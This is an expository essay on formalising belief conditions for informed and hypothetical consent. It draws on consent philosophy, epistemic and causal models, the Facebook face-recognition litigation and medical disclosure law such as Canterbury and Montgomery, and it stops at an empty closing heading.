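# Informed and hypothetical consent as formal conditions on what people believe

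## What consent does and what a formal definition must capture

Consent is a kind of permission that makes it acceptable for someone to do what would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Consent is informed when that person knows and understands enough about what they are permitting. Doctors and researchers work under detailed standards for informed consent. How much a person must know and understand, and which mistakes invalidate their consent, are largely questions about what people believe.

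Suppose a tenant has phoned for a plumber. The intercom rings, a man says he is the plumber, and she answers, "Yes, come up." Her answer permits him to enter her flat if he is the plumber, but not if he is a stranger who has found out that she is expecting one. She says the same words for the same reasons in both cases, but in the second she is wrong about who she is letting in. Manson (2016), in *Permissive consent*, draws the same contrast with a woman who nods when a man asks to kiss her hand. Her nod permits the kiss, but not if he is impersonating her lover or has threatened to kill her.

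The tenant is the consent-giver (G), and the man at the door is the consent-seeker (R). Her "yes" is a token of consent, the observable act of agreeing. Consent is valid when the token makes the act permissible. A belief condition is a requirement on what G or R must know, believe or not falsely believe for the consent to be valid.

### A power over other people's duties

Before the tenant speaks, R owes her in particular a duty to stay out, and her consent releases him from it. *Consent* (Dougherty 2021) defines permissive consent as something that releases people from duties. Philosophers call the capacity to do this a normative power. Promising is another normative power, but *The Case for Consent Pluralism* (Keiser 2022) notes that a promise puts an obligation on the person who makes it, while consent gives a permission to the person who receives it.

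Consent releases only the person it is given to, and only for the act it covers. Manson notes that if G lets one friend take her vintage motorbike, a second friend still wrongs her by taking it, and the first friend wrongs her if he takes her cutlery instead. Consent also does not settle whether the act is right overall. In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) imagines an owner who lends his car to someone rushing to the airport. The borrower no longer violates the owner's right, but taking the car may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the owner's family needs the car.

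Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, provide a notation that fits this picture. They write O_{b→a} for a duty that b owes to a, E_a for "a sees to it that", ¬ for "not" and ◇ for "it is possible that". A power to impose a duty is then ◇E_a O_{b→a} E_b φ: a can bring it about that b owes it to a to make φ true. Consent works in the opposite direction, and the same symbols can express it:

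◇E_G ¬O_{R→G} ¬E_R φ

The formula means that G can bring it about that R no longer owes it to G to refrain from φ. The ◇ indicates that G has this power but may not have used it, so the duty may still stand. Without the ◇, the formula would imply that the duty is gone. But the formula includes no condition on what G believes, so it does not distinguish the plumber from the stranger. The language that Markovich and colleagues use also has an operator for knowledge, so one could add a belief condition, but it is difficult to know which one to add.

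Wanting something is different from permitting it. In one of Manson's cases, a woman would like a suitor to kiss her hand, but she tells him no because a wealthier suitor is watching. He kisses it anyway, which is what she wanted, but Manson argues that he has wronged her. People also permit things without wanting them. They may reluctantly consent to the least bad of several poor options, or lend a car as a gesture of friendship without caring whether the friend ever drives it. So even with a perfect record of G's preferences, we could not tell what G has permitted.

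Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, argues that consent never has this power, partly because there are reasons for and against an act before anyone agrees to it, and it is puzzling how agreeing could add to them or take any away. Hurtig concedes that nearly everyone else disagrees.

### A state of mind, a communication, or both

On the mental view, consent is an attitude G holds, and the spoken "yes" only lets R know about it. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend this view in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, but they disagree about which attitude counts as consent. Hurd proposes an intention that R perform the act, Alexander a waiver of one's right to complain, and Westen a state of acquiescence. On the communicative view, which John Kleinig holds, nothing changes between G and R until G has conveyed something to R. Hybrid views require both the attitude and its expression.

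Hurtig argues for the mental view with an example. You write to a friend asking to stay at their house. The friend reads your letter on Monday and posts a welcoming reply that evening, which reaches you on Wednesday. Hurtig finds it obvious that the friend consented on Monday and you found out on Wednesday, whereas Kleinig seems forced to say that the consent happened on Wednesday. A paralysed patient with a clear mind, who agrees to an operation but cannot signal it, is an even harder case for Kleinig.

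Manson, however, gives a case against the mental view. An employee has bought an old motorbike that she believes is broken. Her boss asks to take it for a ride, and to win favour she says "Sure", planning to act surprised when it does not start. In her own mind she has waived nothing, since she thinks there will be no ride. The bike works and the boss rides it, but it is hard to see how he has wronged her. Defenders of the mental view can answer that he did wrong her but is not to blame, because he had good reason to rely on her word. That answer is possible here, but a similar answer is much less attractive for the suitor who heard a plain "no", because the mental view implies that he did not violate the woman's right at all, however blameworthy he was.

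Hybrid views, which combine the two requirements, are also disputed. Renzo objects that if communication has to succeed, G loses control over her own permissions whenever her email lands in a spam filter. A weaker version requires only that G try to communicate. Against this version, Renzo describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from the father's car, and who silently waives his right so that the son will not become a thief. Renzo thinks this consent is defective, because the son was not responding to it, and that something is still owed, such as an apology. Manson rejects hybrid views on the ground that saying "yes" is an act G performs so that R will recognise what she is doing, not a report of something already completed in her mind. According to the blog post *Overview on the metaphysics of consent* (2019), the philosopher Schnüriger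 regards most hybrid views as poorly motivated, since G's state of mind already helps to determine whether she is performing the act of consenting. Keiser holds that attitudes and behaviour can each create permissions, depending on the context.

A formal model can stay neutral between views of consent if it treats G's attitude, G's token and R's awareness of them as separate variables, each with its own time. In the letter case, G has the attitude on Monday and R becomes aware of it on Wednesday. Each view of consent is then a different rule for deriving a permission from these variables.

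The token can fail to bind whichever rule one picks. Simmons (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent*, gives five conditions for binding consent: G must have the relevant knowledge, intend to consent, be competent, act voluntarily, and agree to something that people are able to permit (most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave). The knowledge condition fails when someone has misled G, or when G does not know crucial facts through no negligence of her own.

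That last qualification matters because the employee with the motorbike was also mistaken about a material fact, one that would have changed her answer, yet her "Sure" still seems valid. A rule that any false belief about a material fact cancels consent would therefore be too strong. Apparently it also matters where the mistake came from and who knew about it.

### Agreement that nobody gave

When there is no token, people sometimes appeal to hypothetical consent, which is agreement that G would have given under stated conditions. Simmons distinguishes three kinds. Ideal consent is what a fully rational person would agree to, and some political philosophers use it to justify the state's authority over citizens who never accepted it. Counterfactual consent is what actual people could or would have agreed to if pressed for an answer. Dispositional consent is what actual people would have agreed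 to if they had been able to answer, as with an injured person who arrives at a hospital unconscious.

Simmons holds that only dispositional consent justifies an act by consent. Appeals to the other two are really arguments that an arrangement is best, or at least acceptable, whatever anyone agreed to. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives an argument that helps explain why. Suppose an act is permissible because G would consent, and G would consent for certain reasons. Then those reasons make the act permissible, and the consent seems to add nothing. For example, if a rational citizen would accept the state because life without one is terrible, then that fact already justifies the state.

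Enoch replies that hypothetical consent sometimes adds to the explanation. An unconscious patient might have accepted a blood transfusion out of fear of death, a sense of duty to her family, or the wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whenever she would have agreed, no matter why, then the fact that she would have agreed explains something that no single reason does. The reply works well for "had she been conscious" but less well for "had he been rational", because on many accounts of rationality, asking what a rational person would accept already means asking what there is good reason to accept.

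Counterfactual consent is harder to classify, since it too concerns actual people with their actual reasons. One plausible reason to set it apart is that G was there to be asked, so acting on a guess about her answer bypasses a power she could have used. Even dispositional consent faces a version of this worry, which Enoch also discusses, because a power has its normal effect only when someone exercises it.

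Another of Enoch's examples does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds. A walker is about to step onto a collapsing bridge, and you share no language, so you hold him back. He is conscious and refusing, but if he knew the bridge was collapsing, he would agree to be held back or change his plans. He would still be recognisably the same man if he learned this one fact, but giving him every fact and better reasoning would start to turn him into an ideal person. On Simmons's view, that ideal person's consent cannot provide a consent-based justification.

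### Worlds, probabilities and interventions

A world model formally describes the possible states of the world, what causes what, and what each agent believes. The intercom example is enough to introduce the main tools.

A possible world, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, only has to specify the features that matter in the context, not a whole universe. Three worlds are enough here. In w1 the plumber is at the door, in w2 a stranger is there claiming to be the plumber, and in w3 nobody is there. G can rule out w3 because she hears a voice on the intercom, but the voice does not help her tell w1 from w2.

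Under the standard definition of knowledge, presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G knows a proposition if it is true in every world that her information leaves open. So G knows that someone is at the door. She does not know that it is the plumber, even in w1, where it is the plumber, because she cannot exclude w2. If valid consent required this kind of knowledge about R's identity, nobody could validly consent over an ordinary intercom.

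Belief is less demanding, because it can be false. G believes in both w1 and w2 that the plumber is at the door, but she is right only in w1. Requiring G's belief to be true would separate the two worlds, but it would also cancel the employee's consent to the motorbike ride. One could instead require that R not know that G is mistaken. If p stands for "the plumber is at the door", K for knowledge and B for belief, this condition rules out K_R(¬p ∧ B_G p), where R knows that p is false and that G believes it. The stranger is in that situation with respect to the tenant, but the boss, who thought the motorbike worked, did not know that the employee believed otherwise.

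Belief also comes in degrees, which probabilities can represent. Suppose that before the intercom rings, G gives w1 a probability of 0.38, w2 0.02 and w3 0.60. The ring rules out w3, so her probability that the plumber is at the door rises to 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 0.95. She can knowingly take the remaining 5 per cent risk, which is different from never having thought of it.

These tools are weakest at that point. Standard epistemic logic starts from a fixed list of propositions, so it cannot represent a possibility that G has never thought of. Most formal models of belief also make G logically omniscient, meaning that she sees every consequence of what she believes, whereas real people read a form and miss what follows from it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, makes the related point that informed consent requires a person to understand the information, not just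 have it.

To find out whether the lie made any difference, one needs a causal model. In the kind that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes, an equation for each variable gives its value in terms of its direct causes. Let every variable be 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Claim = 1 if Plumber = 1 or Lie = 1, otherwise 0
- Belief = Claim
- Answer = Belief

When a lying stranger is at the door (Plumber = 0, Lie = 1), Claim, Belief and Answer all equal 1, and G lets him in. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(Claim=0), the stranger does not claim to be the plumber, so Belief and Answer drop to 0. Plumber stays at 0 because changing an effect does not change its causes. G would therefore have refused without the lie. If she were a tenant who lets anyone in, the last equation would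 be Answer = 1, and the lie would change her belief but not her answer.

Each kind of hypothetical consent corresponds to a different edit of such a model. For the unconscious patient, we set "able to answer" to 1 and leave everything else about her unchanged. For counterfactual consent we set "asked" to 1, and for the walker we correct a single belief. Ideal consent requires replacing the equation that turns G's beliefs and values into an answer, which makes it much less clear whether the answer is still G's.

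This analysis was easy because the example stipulates what the tenant believes and how she would respond. In real cases someone has to find this out, which raises three questions. How should a model represent the beliefs of G and R, including what G has misunderstood or never considered? What distinguishes manipulation from genuine persuasion, given that a lie and an honest explanation both work by changing what G believes? Can anyone use G's actual values to establish what she would have agreed to, or does every such attempt rely on idealized preferences, meaning what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better?

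## Facebook photo tagging: a consent record without beliefs

In 2010 Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions, which suggested names for the people in users' photos. Users in Illinois later sued, alleging that the company had stored data about their faces without their consent. *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2025) uses the case to illustrate a formal model of consent for people and software agents. The model records who agreed to what, for what purpose and until when, but it has no variable for what anyone believes. The case therefore shows how much a model can describe about consent without a belief condition.

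### What Facebook did and what the law required

According to *Patel v. Facebook, Inc.* (2019), the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in the lawsuit, the software looked for faces in each uploaded photo and computed a "face signature" from features such as the distance between the eyes. It then compared the signature with "face templates" that Facebook had built from users' earlier photos. If one matched, Facebook could suggest tagging that person. Facebook kept the templates but not the signatures.

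The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) requires a company, before it collects biometric data, to tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, why, and for how long, and to obtain a written release. The users alleged that Facebook had done none of this. Facebook argued that its user agreement and data policy were enough. The trial judge, in an order reprinted with the Ninth Circuit opinion, found it plausible that neither using Facebook nor reading its policy would have alerted people to the collection.

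No court decided who was right. A judge in the Northern District of California left it to a jury to decide whether the software scanned "face geometry" at all (*In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation*, 2018), and the parties settled before trial. The judge approved the $650 million settlement in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021), and each person who made a claim would get at least $345. Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off by default and to delete class members' templates unless they expressly consented after a separate disclosure.

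### The consent instance

Apeiron and colleagues define consent as an action that removes the normative consequences of infringing a norm that protects someone's sovereignty. Sovereignty is a person's control over their body, goods and knowledge. The infringement must have a purpose and conditions. In the model, L is the set of norms in force, and every resource has a single owner. An action is a pair ⟨p, r⟩, where p is what the action makes true and r is the resource it uses or affects, as in ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩.

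If R wants to perform an action t on something that G owns, R needs a consent instance:

⟨G, R, N, g_R, t⟩

Here N is the set of norms that G and R have agreed on, and g_R is the goal that R has stated. When R has asked for consent, N contains at least one authorisation and one commitment:

- AU = ⟨G, R, c, ⟨p, r⟩⟩ authorises R to perform the action while condition c holds. The condition has the form c_det ∧ ¬c_exp, where c_det starts the authorisation and c_exp ends it.
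- CO = ⟨R, G, p, g_R⟩ commits R to bringing about the stated goal once p is true.

With U for the user and F for Facebook, the two norms in the tagging case are:

- AU = ⟨U, F, uploadedPhoto ∧ ¬deletedAccount, ⟨scannedPhoto, photo⟩⟩
- CO = ⟨F, U, scannedPhoto, suggestTag⟩

So Facebook may scan a photo from when the user uploads it until she deletes her account. If it scans the photo, it must suggest a tag.

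A consent instance is in one of seven states. It starts as Negotiating, and becomes Active if the parties agree on N or Deferred if they do not. From Active it can move to Unrealised (the authorisation expires before R acts), Renegotiate (one party withdraws), Violated (someone breaks a norm in N) or Honoured (the parties fulfil every norm in N). The passage of time alone does not change the state, so a parent who lets her child take the car and then falls asleep is still consenting.

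### How the model finds the violation

L initially prohibits Facebook from deleting the user's account, scanning her photo and storing biometric data from it. When Facebook wants to scan the photo, an algorithm identifies the user as its owner and searches L for an authorisation. There is none, so Facebook has to ask her. If she agrees, AU and CO enter L. Newer norms take priority over older ones, so the authorisation overrides the prohibition on scanning. But N contains no authorisation for ⟨storedBioData, photo⟩, so the prohibition on storing still stands, just as a friend with permission to borrow a motorbike still may not take the cutlery. Facebook breaks this prohibition by storing the data.

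Oddly, the life cycle does not register this violation, because the algorithm that updates the states checks only the norms in N. Applying it to four possible sequences of events gives these results:

| What happens after the user agrees | State of the consent instance | Prohibition on storing face data |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook scans the photo and suggests a tag | Honoured | Kept |
| Facebook scans the photo and suggests no tag | Violated | Kept |
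| Facebook scans the photo, suggests a tag and stores face data | Honoured | Broken |
| The user deletes her account before any scan | Unrealised | Kept |

The third row describes what the Illinois users alleged. The model allows us to fix it by adding the prohibition on storing to N. The second row is harder to defend. Facebook told the trial court that in 2014 it could match about 67 per cent of detected faces with users, so many scans would have produced no suggestion. The model would count each of these scans as a violation of consent, though few users would feel wronged by it.

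The model also leaves out two parts of the Illinois law. The law requires a release from the person whose face is in the photo, but the algorithm has Facebook ask the photo's owner. If a user uploads a picture of a friend, Facebook would ask the user. The law also requires the company to inform people before they sign, but in the model any authorisation can lift the prohibition. Adding a proposition such as informedInWriting to the start condition c_det would show only that Facebook had sent the information, not that the person had read or understood it.

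### Two users with the same record

Suppose Ana and Ben each upload a photo of themselves and click "Agree" when Facebook asks to scan it to suggest tags. Ana knows that the software will analyse her face and compare it with stored templates. Ben thinks that the suggestions come from captions his friends have typed, and that "scan" refers to a virus check. He would refuse if he knew that the software would analyse his face, so that fact is material. Facebook scans both photos, suggests the right tags and stores nothing.

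Ana and Ben have the same kind of consent instance, with the same authorisation, commitment, stated goal and action. Both instances go from Negotiating to Active to Honoured. The facts the model tracks, such as uploadedPhoto and scannedPhoto, are also the same for both. The algorithms that check for consent and update its state use only this information, so they must give the same results for Ana and Ben.

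Their beliefs could matter only in a function called negotiate, which takes the two parties, the goal and the action, and returns either a set of agreed norms or a failure. Apeiron and colleagues do not specify how it works, but they mention that a negotiation may look like an ordinary consent request on a website. In that case, Ben's click counts as a successful negotiation. One could stipulate that negotiate fails whenever G has misunderstood something important, but then the entire belief condition would be part of an undefined function.

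Ben's consent might still be valid if Facebook gave him an accurate explanation and he did not bother to read it, because Simmons's knowledge condition does not excuse ignorance caused by G's own negligence. But if he read the explanation carefully and it was misleading, he is not to blame for his mistake. His record is the same as Ana's in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell whether he was negligent or misled.

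Something similar seems to have happened to real users. The US consumer protection regulator, the FTC (2019), accused Facebook of repeatedly using deceptive disclosures and settings. World Privacy Forum's *Highlights of the FTC and DOJ Facebook complaint and order* quotes the complaint's account of a revised data policy, which emphasised that users would need to "turn on" face recognition. For people who still had the old Tag Suggestions setting, it was already on unless they had opted out. According to the complaint, this affected about 60 million users. Users who disliked face recognition would leave the setting alone if they believed the policy, and so would users who knew it was on and liked it. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *Consumer Cases* that Facebook used this setting to infer consent to further uses of face recognition, when many users did not know that it applied to them by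 default.

### Insincere consent and deception

Apeiron and colleagues write that their model makes it possible to identify insincere consent and deception. None of the nine use cases they work through involves either, so readers have to construct their own examples to test the claim.

For insincere consent, they mention a variant of Manson's motorbike case in which an owner tells a friend he can ride her motorbike, knowing it is broken. They consider this a breach of their requirement that consent be feasible. But the model could, again, check feasibility only during the negotiation. If the negotiation succeeds, the instance becomes Active, and because the friend cannot ride the motorbike, the instance becomes Unrealised when the authorisation expires. The same thing happens if the owner is sincere and the friend never finds the time. In Manson's own version, the motorbike works and the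 boss rides it, so the instance ends as Honoured. That is arguably the right result, since the boss does not seem to have wronged the employee, but the model produces it without taking the employee's insincerity into account.

Apeiron and colleagues adopt the hybrid view, on which consent requires both an attitude and its expression. Surprisingly, their consent instance records what G has expressed but not her attitude, so in practice it fits the communicative view better.

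The model handles deception slightly better, because it represents R's real goal separately from its stated one. The algorithm for seeking consent starts with R's real goal, g, and the function determineStatedGoal then chooses the goal, g_R, that R will tell G. Apeiron and colleagues include this function because the two goals can differ, but the consent instance contains only g_R.

Suppose Facebook's real reason for scanning photos is to test software that it wants to sell to the police, but it tells users only that it wants to suggest tags. It scans the photos, suggests tags and stores nothing. Every instance ends as Honoured, even for users who would have refused had they known the real reason. If Facebook instead lies because it wants to store face data, and then does so, the model registers a broken prohibition. It would register the same one if Facebook had been honest about its goal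 and an engineer had later stored the data by accident. The broken prohibition shows that an act was unauthorised, but concluding that anyone lied would require further evidence.

A definition of deception has to refer to what R is trying to make G believe. Adding g to the record and flagging every case where it differs from g_R would not be enough. A man who borrows a car to get to the airport may also hope to impress a colleague with it, and keeping that to himself deceives nobody. R can also be truthful about its goal and lie about something else, such as how long it will keep the data. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, lists some of the missing work as future research, including comparison with people's intuitions about consent and the use of an agent's intentions to judge how serious a violation is.

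### What a fuller model would need

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, an earlier paper that Apeiron and colleagues cite, gives nine criteria for consent. Few of them appear in the 2025 model:

| Criterion | What it requires | In the 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | G communicates the consent | Yes, through the agreed norms N |
| Free will | Nobody coerces G | No |
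| Truth | G's beliefs are true and complete | No |
| Capacity | G is mentally fit | No |
| Cognition | G has the right beliefs and intentions | No |
| Attention | G is using her mental faculties | No |
| Statutes | G meets legal criteria, such as a minimum age | Possible, as norms in L |
| Power | R does not subjugate G | No |
| Honesty | R does not mislead G | Only R's stated goal |

The truth criterion distinguishes Ana from Ben. Taken literally, it is far too strong, because nobody has complete beliefs about anything. Singh also gives a narrower version, which covers only beliefs that bear on the consent and requires them to include the relevant facts. Even this would invalidate the consent of the employee who wrongly thought her motorbike was broken. Attention and honesty help explain why a mistake matters more in some cases than in others. Ben fails on attention if he skimmed an accurate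 explanation, but if he carefully read a misleading one, the problem is that Facebook was not honest with him. Singh sorts the criteria into objective, subjective and practical standards of validity, but does not say what follows when consent meets only some of them.

The power criterion casts doubt on whether users negotiate at all. In one of the nine use cases, the user lets Facebook scan her photo but refuses to let it collect biometric data, and Facebook accepts her terms. But real users had to accept Facebook's terms to open an account. Singh criticises notice and choice, the standard practice in computing, in which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. People cannot work out how companies will combine and share their information, and they accept whatever terms they get because the terms are complex and non-negotiable.

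A fuller model would also need R's beliefs. Singh, following Alexander, distinguishes wrongdoing, which is causing harm by acting without G's true mental consent, from culpability, which is acting without believing that the consent exists. If Ben's misunderstanding invalidates his consent, Facebook wrongs him by scanning his photo. Whether Facebook is also culpable depends on what it believed about Ben's state of mind, which the 2025 model doesn't represent either.

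Even with variables for beliefs, we would still have to find out their values. The trial judge in the Facebook case contrasted it with a lawsuit about a basketball video game. To create characters with their own faces, players of that game had to press "continue" on a notice about the face scan, then stand close to a camera and slowly turn their heads for about 15 minutes. The judge wrote that these players "indisputably knew" that the company would collect their biometric data. Uploading a holiday photo is much weaker evidence that someone knows this. Under the settlement, a user who turns on face recognition after a separate disclosure has probably at least noticed that the feature exists, although Ben could still click through the disclosure without reading it.

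## The patient before an operation: what must be known

Ben clicked "Agree" alone at a screen, where nobody could notice his mistake, but surgeons usually talk to their patients before operating. Patients in the US, the UK and elsewhere can sue a doctor who fails to warn them of an important risk, so courts have had to decide which facts a doctor must disclose. Philosophers have asked which facts the patient must understand. A doctor can explain a risk properly to a patient who takes in very little of it, which meets the first requirement but not the second.

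### From medical custom to the patient's decision

In 1959 Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk-typist at the FBI, had an operation on his spine for severe back pain. About 1 per cent of such operations cause paralysis, but according to Canterbury and his mother, the surgeon, William Spence, did not mention this. When his mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed, and a few hours later he could not move his legs. Spence testified that it was not good practice to tell patients about the risk, because doing so might deter them from surgery they needed.

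Most American courts at the time would have asked whether doctors in the area customarily disclosed such a risk. The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) rejected this approach. The judges doubted that doctors had any settled custom, and held that because the patient decides on treatment, medical custom should not determine what he is told. They called a risk material if a reasonable person, in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position, would likely consider "the risk or cluster of risks" significant when deciding. They conceded that it would be ideal for the patient if the doctor disclosed whatever that particular patient would find significant, but they thought it unfair to make doctors guess. Doctors need not mention dangers that the patient already knows about or that most people know about, such as infection.

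In 1985, the House of Lords left disclosure in the UK largely to medical opinion. The case that changed this concerned Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a baby in 1999. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10 per cent risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and because she believed most women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he was born with cerebral palsy. The Scottish courts rejected Montgomery's claim on the ground that a responsible body of doctors would also have said nothing.

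The UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) reversed that decision. Under its test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second half of the test comes from an Australian case in which a surgeon failed to warn a woman who was already blind in one eye of a risk to the other. The judges added that a percentage alone cannot settle whether a risk is material, because that also depends on how the complication would affect the patient's life and what the alternatives are. A doctor does not fulfil the duty by reciting technical information that the patient cannot follow, or by getting a signature. But the doctor need not discuss the risks with a patient who declines to hear about them.

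The court later limited this change. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a consultant had not told a patient about a type of anti-inflammatory drug, because she thought it inappropriate for him. As Heywood and Miola (2025) explain in *Back to the future?*, the judges decided that medical opinion determines which alternative treatments are reasonable, and that doctors have to disclose only those, because they wanted to avoid uncertainty and defensive medicine. Heywood and Miola reply that separating alternatives from risks goes against the spirit of the 2015 judgment, which relied on the fact that Montgomery could have had a caesarean. British doctors therefore still largely decide which options to disclose, although patients' interests now determine which risks of those options they must disclose.

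### How much the patient must understand

All these rules are about what the doctor does. Faden and Beauchamp argued in 1986 that valid consent also requires the patient to understand every true proposition about the act that would incline her towards or against agreeing. This view is appealing if the point of consent is to let people act on their own preferences and values, because a patient who does not know a fact that would have swayed her may end up with an operation that her own values count against.

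Millum and Bromwich, in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, argue that a patient needs to understand only three things: that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. Without the first two, her "yes" would not be an act of consent. They derive the third from the fact that consent changes what one person may do to another. If a doctor asks to "draw" a patient's blood and the patient thinks she wants to sketch it, his agreement does not permit her to put a needle in his arm. But he need not know everything else about the procedure, just as someone who has never had sex can consent to it without knowing what it will feel like.

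Their main argument against the demanding view uses a cancer patient, Miguel, whose doctor asks him to try an experimental injection. In one version, the injection has risks that no scientist knows about and that might well have changed Miguel's mind, yet his consent seems valid. If it were not, nobody could consent to an experimental treatment. A defender of the demanding view could require Miguel to understand only the relevant facts that his doctor knows. This gives the right answer in a second version, where she knows of a risk and keeps it from him, because his consent then seems invalid. But Miguel's beliefs can be the same in both versions, so what he understands cannot explain why his consent is valid in only one of them.

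Millum and Bromwich argue that the difference lies in the doctor's conduct. By withholding something she has reason to think would matter to Miguel, she gains illegitimate control over his decision. This also explains a case in which beards make Miguel so anxious that he would have refused had he known that the lead researcher has one. The doctor knows about the beard but has no reason to think it matters to Miguel, so she is not withholding it to control his decision, and his consent is valid. The same reasoning applies to the employee with the motorbike, since her boss was not exploiting her mistake.

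The second half of the Montgomery test is very close to this idea, because it too depends on what the doctor knows or should know about the particular patient. Both also allow for the patient who would rather not hear about the risks. On a literal reading of the demanding view, by contrast, her consent is invalid if one of those risks would have put her off, even though she chose not to know about them.

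However, the minimal view still depends on which facts would have swayed the patient. Suppose Miguel's doctor hides the third risk from him, but he has already read about it. Millum and Bromwich say she has wronged him by trying to control his decision, but his consent is valid because she did not succeed. To tell whether she succeeded, we need to know what Miguel believed and whether the missing information made a difference to him. Their account moves these questions from the understanding condition to a condition on control, where they are just as hard to answer.

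### What patients understand

On the demanding view, much actual consent to surgery is probably invalid. Falagas and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, reviewed studies of patients who had agreed to surgery or to take part in research. Overall understanding was adequate in only 6 of the 21 surgical studies that measured it (29 per cent), and understanding of the risks was adequate in 5 of 14 (36 per cent). These are percentages of studies, not of patients.

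*How informed is signed consent?* (Byrne, Napier and Cuschieri, 1988) reports interviews with 100 patients two to five days after their operations. All of them knew that they had had an operation, but 27 did not know which organ it was on and 44 did not know exactly what the surgeon had done. Consent depends on what G understands when she gives it, and some patients may have understood these facts when they signed but forgotten them by the interview. Interviewing patients days later can therefore make them look less informed than they were.

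The same problem affects most of the 14 studies of clinical trials that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed in *The reality of informed consent*. The results ranged widely, from a malaria vaccine study in Mali, where only 7 per cent of participants understood the side effects, to a study in Botswana, where around 90 per cent understood the risks. Some participants did not meet even the minimal conditions for valid consent on either view, because they did not know that they could refuse. In the Malian study, 85 per cent of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, but only 21 per cent of rural ones did.

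People can do much better when the text is clear and they answer straight away. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a description of an imaginary diagnostic procedure, and the participants answered 6.81 of 8 questions correctly on average. But about 70 per cent had a university degree, and none was deciding about a real procedure. The way patients get their information may matter too. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial in which patients who could ask GPT-3 about a heart scan called coronary angiography understood the scan's risks better than patients who got the usual explanation from a physician.

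Asking patients whether they have understood does not help much. In an Argentinian study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska include, 51 per cent of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14 per cent scored high when tested. Among the Romanian adults, self-rated and tested understanding were only moderately correlated (0.35). If a model includes "I understand" as evidence of understanding, it would therefore have to be given little weight.

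### Never having thought of a risk

A patient can fail to understand a risk in several ways. Let p be "this operation can cause paralysis". As before, K_G p means that G knows p, and B_G p means that she believes it. We can add A_G p to mean that G is aware of p, which is to say that she is able to consider the possibility that p, whether or not she thinks it is true.

| G's state of mind | In symbols | Would she ask about the risk? |
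|---|---|---|
| She knows about the risk | A_G p ∧ K_G p | She may want details |
| She wonders whether there is one | A_G p ∧ ¬B_G p ∧ ¬B_G ¬p | Probably |
| She thinks there is none | A_G p ∧ B_G ¬p | She sees no need to |
| She has never thought of it | ¬A_G p | She cannot |

Standard epistemic logic cannot represent the last row, because in the usual models, whenever G does not know p, she knows that she does not know it (¬K_G p implies K_G ¬K_G p). Such a patient could always list what she does not know and ask her doctor about each item.

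The Scottish trial judge in Montgomery's case relied on something like this. Montgomery had told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about the size of the baby, and the obstetrician said she would have explained shoulder dystocia if Montgomery had asked about exact risks. The judge held that Montgomery's general worries created no duty to explain, because she had not asked about specific risks. But a woman who has never heard of shoulder dystocia cannot ask about it. Nor can patients ask about alternative treatments they have never heard of, so it matters a great deal who draws up the list.

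A doctor can make a patient aware of a risk by naming it. She can't name risks that nobody has identified, so she can only say that there may be others, as Miguel's doctor does. Miguel can then consider the general proposition "the injection has some further risk" without being aware of any particular further risk. He can knowingly accept the general risk, as the tenant could at the intercom.

### Agreeing under one description but not another

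A patient can also be aware of an act under one description and not under another. Millum and Bromwich imagine Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert "a needle" into his arm to take a muscle sample. He pictures the thin hypodermic needle used for blood tests. The doctor uses a gun needle, so wide that he would have refused had he known. She had described it accurately on the form and offered to show him the equipment, but he did not look.

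What he has permitted depends, on their account, on what the two of them successfully communicated. Let D_G be the set of needles that Vincent took the request to cover, and D_R the set that the doctor meant. In each of their examples, his permission covers the overlap, D_G ∩ D_R:

| What Vincent took "needle" to mean | What the doctor meant | What he has permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Any medical needle | A gun needle | A gun needle |
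| A hypodermic needle | Any medical needle | A hypodermic needle |
| A hypodermic needle | A gun needle | Nothing |

In the first row, Vincent permits a gun needle even if he has never heard of one. Permission for a category covers its members, but believing something about the category does not mean having beliefs about each member. A formal model therefore needs to represent what G has permitted separately from what she expects to happen.

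Ben and Facebook meant different things by "scan", so his case looks like the third row, and on this account he permitted nothing. Vincent's case is harder to place. He pictured a hypodermic needle, but he may not have taken the request to be about one. If a friend texts that she is waiting outside in her car, you may picture a red car and find a white one, but she has still communicated successfully. Millum and Bromwich tell us what follows from each interpretation, but a doctor would need to find out which one her patient has, most easily by showing him the needle.

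### Models that combine causes and knowledge

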